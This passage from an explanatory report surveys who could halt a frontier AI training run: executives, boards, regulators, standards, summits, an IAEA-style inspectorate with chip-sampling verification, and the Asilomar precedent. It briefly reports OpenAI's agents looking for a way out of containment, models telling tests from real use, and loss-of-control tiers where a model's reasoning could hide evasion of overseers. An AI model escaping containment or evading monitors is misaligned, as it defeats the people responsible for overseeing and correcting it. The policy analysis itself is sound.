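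A wider duty to pay could restrict the scope of training much more. A typical book is about 100,000 tokens, so at $3,000 a book, the 1.8 trillion tokens in the earlier budget would cost $54 billion. Licences should cost far less than a piracy settlement, and developers get most of their text from the web, but even a small fraction of that price would make more data a serious expense.

The EU also requires developers to respect copyright owners who opt out of data mining, and to publish a summary of their training data. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and, for most companies, the largest tenth of the web domains they copied from, by amount of content. The summary helps owners find out whom to sue, but it doesn't forbid any data. California has a similar law, AB 2013. An early version of the FRONTIER package would have overridden it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared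 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). China restricts content more directly. Under a national standard, developers should reject any source if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful.

### The powers compared

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Actor | Instrument | Can it halt training? | Has it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | Control of staff and computers | Yes | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 |
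| Company boards | Authority over executives | Yes, if staff and owners accept it | No known case |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Review of safety decisions | Through the board; its express power covers release | No known case |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoints four of seven directors | Only through the directors | No known case |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approval of safety plans | Only with management's support | No known case |
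| Investors and staff | Votes, share sales, resignations, public letters | No, but they can press for it | Some in the industry credit a staff letter for two of the 2026 pauses |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | Contracts and deliveries | A cloud company could; a chip maker can delay later runs | No known case |
| Power and planning authorities | Permits, emergency cuts | For some hours in Texas; otherwise they delay later runs | No known case |
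| European Commission | AI Act | No, it can restrict sale in the EU | No |
| California, New York and Illinois | SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | No; California can penalise a broken promise to stop | No |
| US Commerce Department | Export controls | It can deny chips to Chinese developers | No known run, but it forced two finished models offline |
| White House | Voluntary review and the Accord | No | No, but it limited the release of GPT-5.6 Sol |
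| Congress | SAFE AI Act and other bills | It could by passing a law | No |
| Chinese government | Filing, licensing and informal orders | Informally, almost certainly; its AI rules cover public services | No known case |
| Privacy authorities | Bans on processing personal data | For the data concerned | Yes, in Brazil in 2024; X agreed to stop in Ireland |
| Courts in copyright cases | Damages and injunctions | Possibly, for the works concerned | No known frontier run |

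## Whether a standard or an international body could settle it

An accepted rule on when training should stop would strengthen the case of anyone trying to stop a training run. OpenAI asked for one in September 2026, when Lehane called for shared standards "regarding when development should slow or stop". Standards bodies, governments and groups of companies have published a good deal about AI risk since 2023. Some of these publications mention stopping, but none sets the point at which a developer must stop.

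### What the standards ask of developers

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, describes a management system for organisations that build or use AI. The organisation must write down criteria for separating acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI systems against them and keep records. An outside auditor can then certify that the management system exists and that staff follow it. Anthropic has held a certificate since January 2025, and OpenAI lists the standard among the influences on its Frontier Governance Framework. But the auditor checks the procedure, so a company that tolerated very large risks could still be certified if it documented them properly.

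The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to a stopping rule in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. NIST writes that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate, so a developer that follows it must choose what level is unacceptable.

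The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are responsible for the technical standards that support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The act requires the remaining risk of these systems to be "judged to be acceptable", again without giving a number. The standards cover particular uses of AI, so they do not limit the training of general-purpose models, for which the EU relies on its code of practice.

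Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to continue only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must first divide each major risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and leave a safety margin. OpenAI has written three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. At the top loss-of-control tier, people could no longer reliably tell from a model's written reasoning whether it was evading them. The company counts a harm as severe if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it treats the model as having crossed it.

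Those are fairly concrete commitments, but OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Its framework covers models it has released and some it uses internally, so reaching the top tier would not automatically end a training run.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the clearest promise to stop. They agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. The promise covers training, but each company sets its own thresholds and nobody can penalise a company that ignores them. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI signed, yet by December 2025 none of their safety policies had conditions for halting development.

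### Forums, panels and summits

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to share safety research and information about threats. It could host the common standards that OpenAI wants, but it has no power to stop a member's training run. Nine governments and the European Commission have a network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024 without China. The network can't stop a training run either. Its institutes run joint tests, partly to learn why different laboratories get different results from the same model.

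Scientific panels have an even smaller role in the decision. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a panel of 40 experts to write yearly reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Bengio and colleagues likewise make no specific policy recommendations in the International AI Safety Report. This restraint helps governments that disagree about policy accept the same evidence, but also keeps the experts from naming a limit on training.

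The US-China talks have produced promises about how armies use AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments agreed in September to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Scott Bessent said the talks aimed to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct line for serious incidents.

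Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Xi also said the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* says Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards, but admitted that they had not defined them. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the contest for AI supremacy. A line for reporting incidents would be useful if a model escaped, but neither government has publicly accepted a limit on training.

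Britain hopes to get further through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that people should be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check developers' safeguards, and AI should serve the public good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

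Burnham has warned that waiting for the Manchester summit in November 2027 would be too slow (*UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026), but his government may not manage to go faster. Few people know what form the compact will take, and the US administration resists international regulation, according to Politico's reporting in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. One person familiar with the discussions suggested something like a coalition of the willing. Such a coalition could produce common tests among middle-sized powers, but most of the largest training runs happen in the United States and China.

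| Text or body | Does it provide for stopping training? | Who decides how much risk is too much? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | The organisation |
| NIST framework | Yes, at an unacceptable risk | The organisation |
| European high-risk standards | No, they cover particular uses | Providers and regulators, case by case |
| EU code of practice | Yes, at an unacceptable risk | The developer, though the Commission can question it |
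| Seoul commitments | Yes, in the extreme | Each company |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | Its members, separately |
| Network of safety institutes | No | Nobody |
| UN panel and International AI Safety Report | No | Nobody, since neither group recommends policy |
| US-China dialogue | No | Nobody so far |

### A regulator that could refuse

A legislature could give the decision to a regulator. Sam Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he would create an agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke safety standards. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 gives governments no specific role. Diario TI points out that the proposal also leaves open who would check that developers respected the limits and what would happen to one that didn't.

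Dario Amodei now wants an agency that can block training. His proposed law would also require a new risk assessment when a company starts using a frontier model internally, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Under the plan, a model would be blocked if its safeguards were not equivalent to its abilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei calls the plan an early outline. Somebody would still have to decide which safeguards are equivalent to which abilities, and most of the disagreement about when to stop is about that decision.

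Governments could also license private regulators. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed this in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private firms to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these firms, which would compete to supervise developers better and at lower cost. The government would still decide how much risk is acceptable, but the technical work would go to people who can keep up with the developers.

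Under this system, developers would look for the most lenient firm. Credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks selling the investments, gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in 2008. A government could reduce this risk by assigning firms to developers at random and revoking the licences of firms that do bad work. California's legislature has passed a modest version of the system, SB 813, which would designate qualified organisations to assess AI risks. Lehane supports the bill but would prefer one federal system.

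Mowshowitz doubts that required risk reports would have much effect unless somebody decides what belongs in them and whether they are good enough. He notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 separate from its own scaling policy, and suspects that companies could write one report for the law and use another to run the business.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

In 2023, OpenAI suggested an authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors would check compliance with a limit. The IAEA's inspectors count nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

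An AI inspectorate would need a similar figure for chips. At 30 per cent of top speed, an H100 performs about 2.6e19 FLOP a day, so a run of 1e26 FLOP takes 3.9 million chip-days. Someone with 10,000 hidden chips would need just over a year, and someone with 100,000 would need 39 days. Inspectors enforcing a limit of 1e26 FLOP would therefore have months to find the smaller cluster but only weeks to find the larger one. Better training methods would shorten both periods.

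The IAEA cannot shut down a reactor, but its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. The five nuclear powers recognised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty also accept far fewer inspections than other members. An AI agency built the same way would have the least power over the United States and China, the two countries where it would matter most.

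An international AI body would also have less time than the IAEA to respond to a violation. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and tested its first bomb nearly four years later, which gave other governments time to negotiate, though they failed. A developer with 100,000 chips could break a limit of 1e26 FLOP before diplomats had time to negotiate, so governments would have to agree on the response beforehand. They would also have to agree on the limit itself, just as they negotiated the obligations that the IAEA's inspectors check.

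### What inspectors would need

The AI company staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research. People can build such tools before they agree on when to use them, which probably helps explain why so many signed. If a government did set a limit, inspectors would need to know where the chips are and what their owners are doing with them.

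Chip accounting is the most advanced part. A handful of companies design and make the best chips, and they have sales records. Researchers at Epoch AI track large data centres using satellite images and building permits. Smaller sites and resold chips are much harder to track. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. A cluster of 140,000 H100s could complete a 1e26 FLOP training run in four weeks.

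Software that reports a chip's location would help. Nvidia has developed an optional version. The Chip Security Act, which Mowshowitz lists among the bills that Amodei supports, would make location checks compulsory for exported chips. But a chip's location doesn't reveal whether its owner is training a model.

Inspectors would need records that owners can't forge. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the parameters in its memory, and the developer would keep a transcript of each run, with its code, data and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer which run each came from, and repeat a small part of that run. A matching fingerprint would show that the transcript was genuine. A fingerprint that the developer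 couldn't account for would reveal a concealed run.

Inspectors can have a good chance of finding a secret training run by checking a small sample of chips. Suppose a developer secretly uses 1,000 of the 100,000 chips in a data centre, enough to reach the draft treaty's limit of 1e24 FLOP in 39 days. If inspectors check 300 chips at random, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent. If the developer uses only 100 chips, that chance rises to 74 per cent, but the run takes more than a year, so inspectors can return many times.

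Reinforcement learning makes limits on training harder to verify. A chip generating answers for customers does almost the same arithmetic as one generating practice attempts for a model in training, so inspectors would have to find out where the text goes. In doing so, they would see trade secrets and perhaps military ones. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. They think governments could eventually combine these into reliable verification, but warn that engineers have not yet built or properly tested many of the devices.

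| Part | What exists in 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Sales records, export licences, satellite tracking of large sites, optional location software | A complete register of chips and owners |
| Records of training runs | Developers' own logs | Records that the owner can't alter, and a way to tell RL from customer use |
| Inspection | Embedded evaluators whom OpenAI and Anthropic admit by choice | A right of entry under an agreed training limit, in both the United States and China |
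| Response to a violation | Export controls and sanctions | Penalties that governments have agreed on in advance |

A country could start by checking its own companies, since a regulator can demand logs and send inspectors without any new hardware. The hardware that doesn't exist yet matters most between rival countries, which can't rely on each other's records.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

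Biologists once stopped a line of research on their own, without inspectors. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. Within two years, researchers had found easier ways to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and the academy turned to Berg for help.

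In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues, including James Watson, published a letter in *Science* asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. No law required scientists to comply, but Berg later wrote that they did so everywhere, despite a good deal of complaint.

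About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide what should happen next. Most were molecular biologists, from more than a dozen countries, joined by some lawyers, officials and journalists. On the last morning they agreed that most of the work could resume, with precautions to match the danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The scientists continued to rule out a few experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens.

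The moratorium had lasted seven months. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into conditions for its grants in June 1976. Further experiments suggested that the danger was much smaller than people had feared, and the NIH soon began to relax its rules.

Asilomar is good evidence that competing researchers can stop for a few months and restart under a conditional rule, but its conditions were unusually favourable. Biologists depended on public grants and published their results, so anyone who broke the pause risked losing funding and reputation, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. AI developers raise money from investors and keep their methods secret. The biologists could also describe in a sentence which experiments they were postponing, whereas a developer does not know which abilities a training run will produce.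 OpenAI's agents also looked for a way out of containment, which a weakened bacterium does not do.

Nobody verified the moratorium either. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building up Biopreparat, a secret biological weapons programme that later used genetic engineering. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, along with the ethics of altering human genes. A few months later, Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium.

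### What experts can settle

Kennedy's complaint separates technical questions from value judgments. Experts can measure what a model does, design tests and decide which incidents a company should report. For example, OpenAI has given its model GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement, according to Diario TI. Outside researchers could check that rating by comparing the model's work with a human research engineer's. But they can't deduce from the rating whether OpenAI should train a successor, because that depends on how much risk people will accept in return for the benefits.

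Some factual questions can also be stated in scientific terms but not answered by scientists in practice. The physicist Alvin Weinberg called them "trans-scientific" in 1972. His example was whether a radiation dose that might raise the mutation rate in mice by half a per cent actually does so. Testing this directly would have taken about eight billion mice.

Rare AI disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model completes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that it fails catastrophically less than once in a million uses, they would need about three million tests without a failure, all realistic enough that the model behaved as it would in real use. Models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from real use, so even three million might not be enough, and someone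 would have to decide whether to proceed without proof.

In Britain, measuring the risk of an industrial plant is separate from deciding how much risk is tolerable. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, its head, Frank Layfield, recommended that the safety regulator publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator did so in 1988, setting the upper limit for a member of the public living near a large industrial plant at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Engineers estimate each plant's risk, but people outside the industry can see the limit and argue about it.

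A 1 per cent chance that a new AI system would kill everyone within a year would expose every person alive to 100 times the risk the British limit allows, and many of them would benefit far less from the system than its developer. The British limit can't simply be applied to AI, because nobody can calculate AI risk the way engineers do for a reactor, and the possible benefits of AI are larger. Still, no government or developer has published a comparable limit for AI, so nobody can check a decision to continue training against one.

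### Who may accept the risk for others

Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but with AI, billions of people would have to rely on someone to answer on their behalf, and the main candidates for that role all have a serious weakness.

Developers know the most about their models and made every decision to pause in 2026. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find that out. Even a wise and honest developer would accept a risk on behalf of people who never bought its product. Amodei says "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

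Elected governments have a better claim because voters can remove them and courts can restrain them. 10 Downing Street quotes Burnham as saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". OpenAI's leaders argued in 2023 that the limits on superintelligence should be set democratically and that users should be free to control their own systems within those limits, according to The Decoder's *openai bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. But if Congress accepts a 5 per cent risk of a worldwide disaster, it also accepts that risk for the roughly 96 per cent of people who live outside the United States.

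A treaty would give some of them a say through their governments, although authoritarian governments would speak for people they had never consulted. It would also take time. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but it did not enter into force until December 1990, after years of dispute over verification. Both governments said they would respect the limit in the meantime, so an informal limit can work while negotiators argue about inspection.

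The debate over feasibility also obscures what the parties want. Amodei opposes a stop partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. If Amodei would not, then even under a perfect treaty he and supporters of a ceiling would still disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

Surveys suggest most people want more caution than they are getting. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 Americans, 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety even if development slowed, and 9 per cent preferred developing AI as fast as possible. The Pew Research Center found that 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not regulate AI enough, while 21 per cent worried more that it would go too far. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and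 the University of Melbourne, 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation.

Support for a ceiling also looks high when pollsters ask about it directly. In an October 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such restrictions, and its figure combines people who want proof of safety with people who want a permanent ban. None of the pollsters in these surveys asked what chance of disaster people would accept for a given benefit. The results are therefore strong evidence against leaving developers unregulated, but they give little support to any particular limit.

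Public deliberation could produce a more considered answer, because participants hear evidence and must discuss the trade-offs. Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried this a year after Asilomar, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA work. The city council halted the riskier experiments for several months and appointed a board of residents, none of them experts in the field. The board questioned scientists on both sides and recommended letting the work go ahead with stricter safeguards than the NIH required. The council made most of the board's recommendations law in February 1977. The council could settle the matter for Cambridge because the laboratories and the people most exposed to them were in the city.
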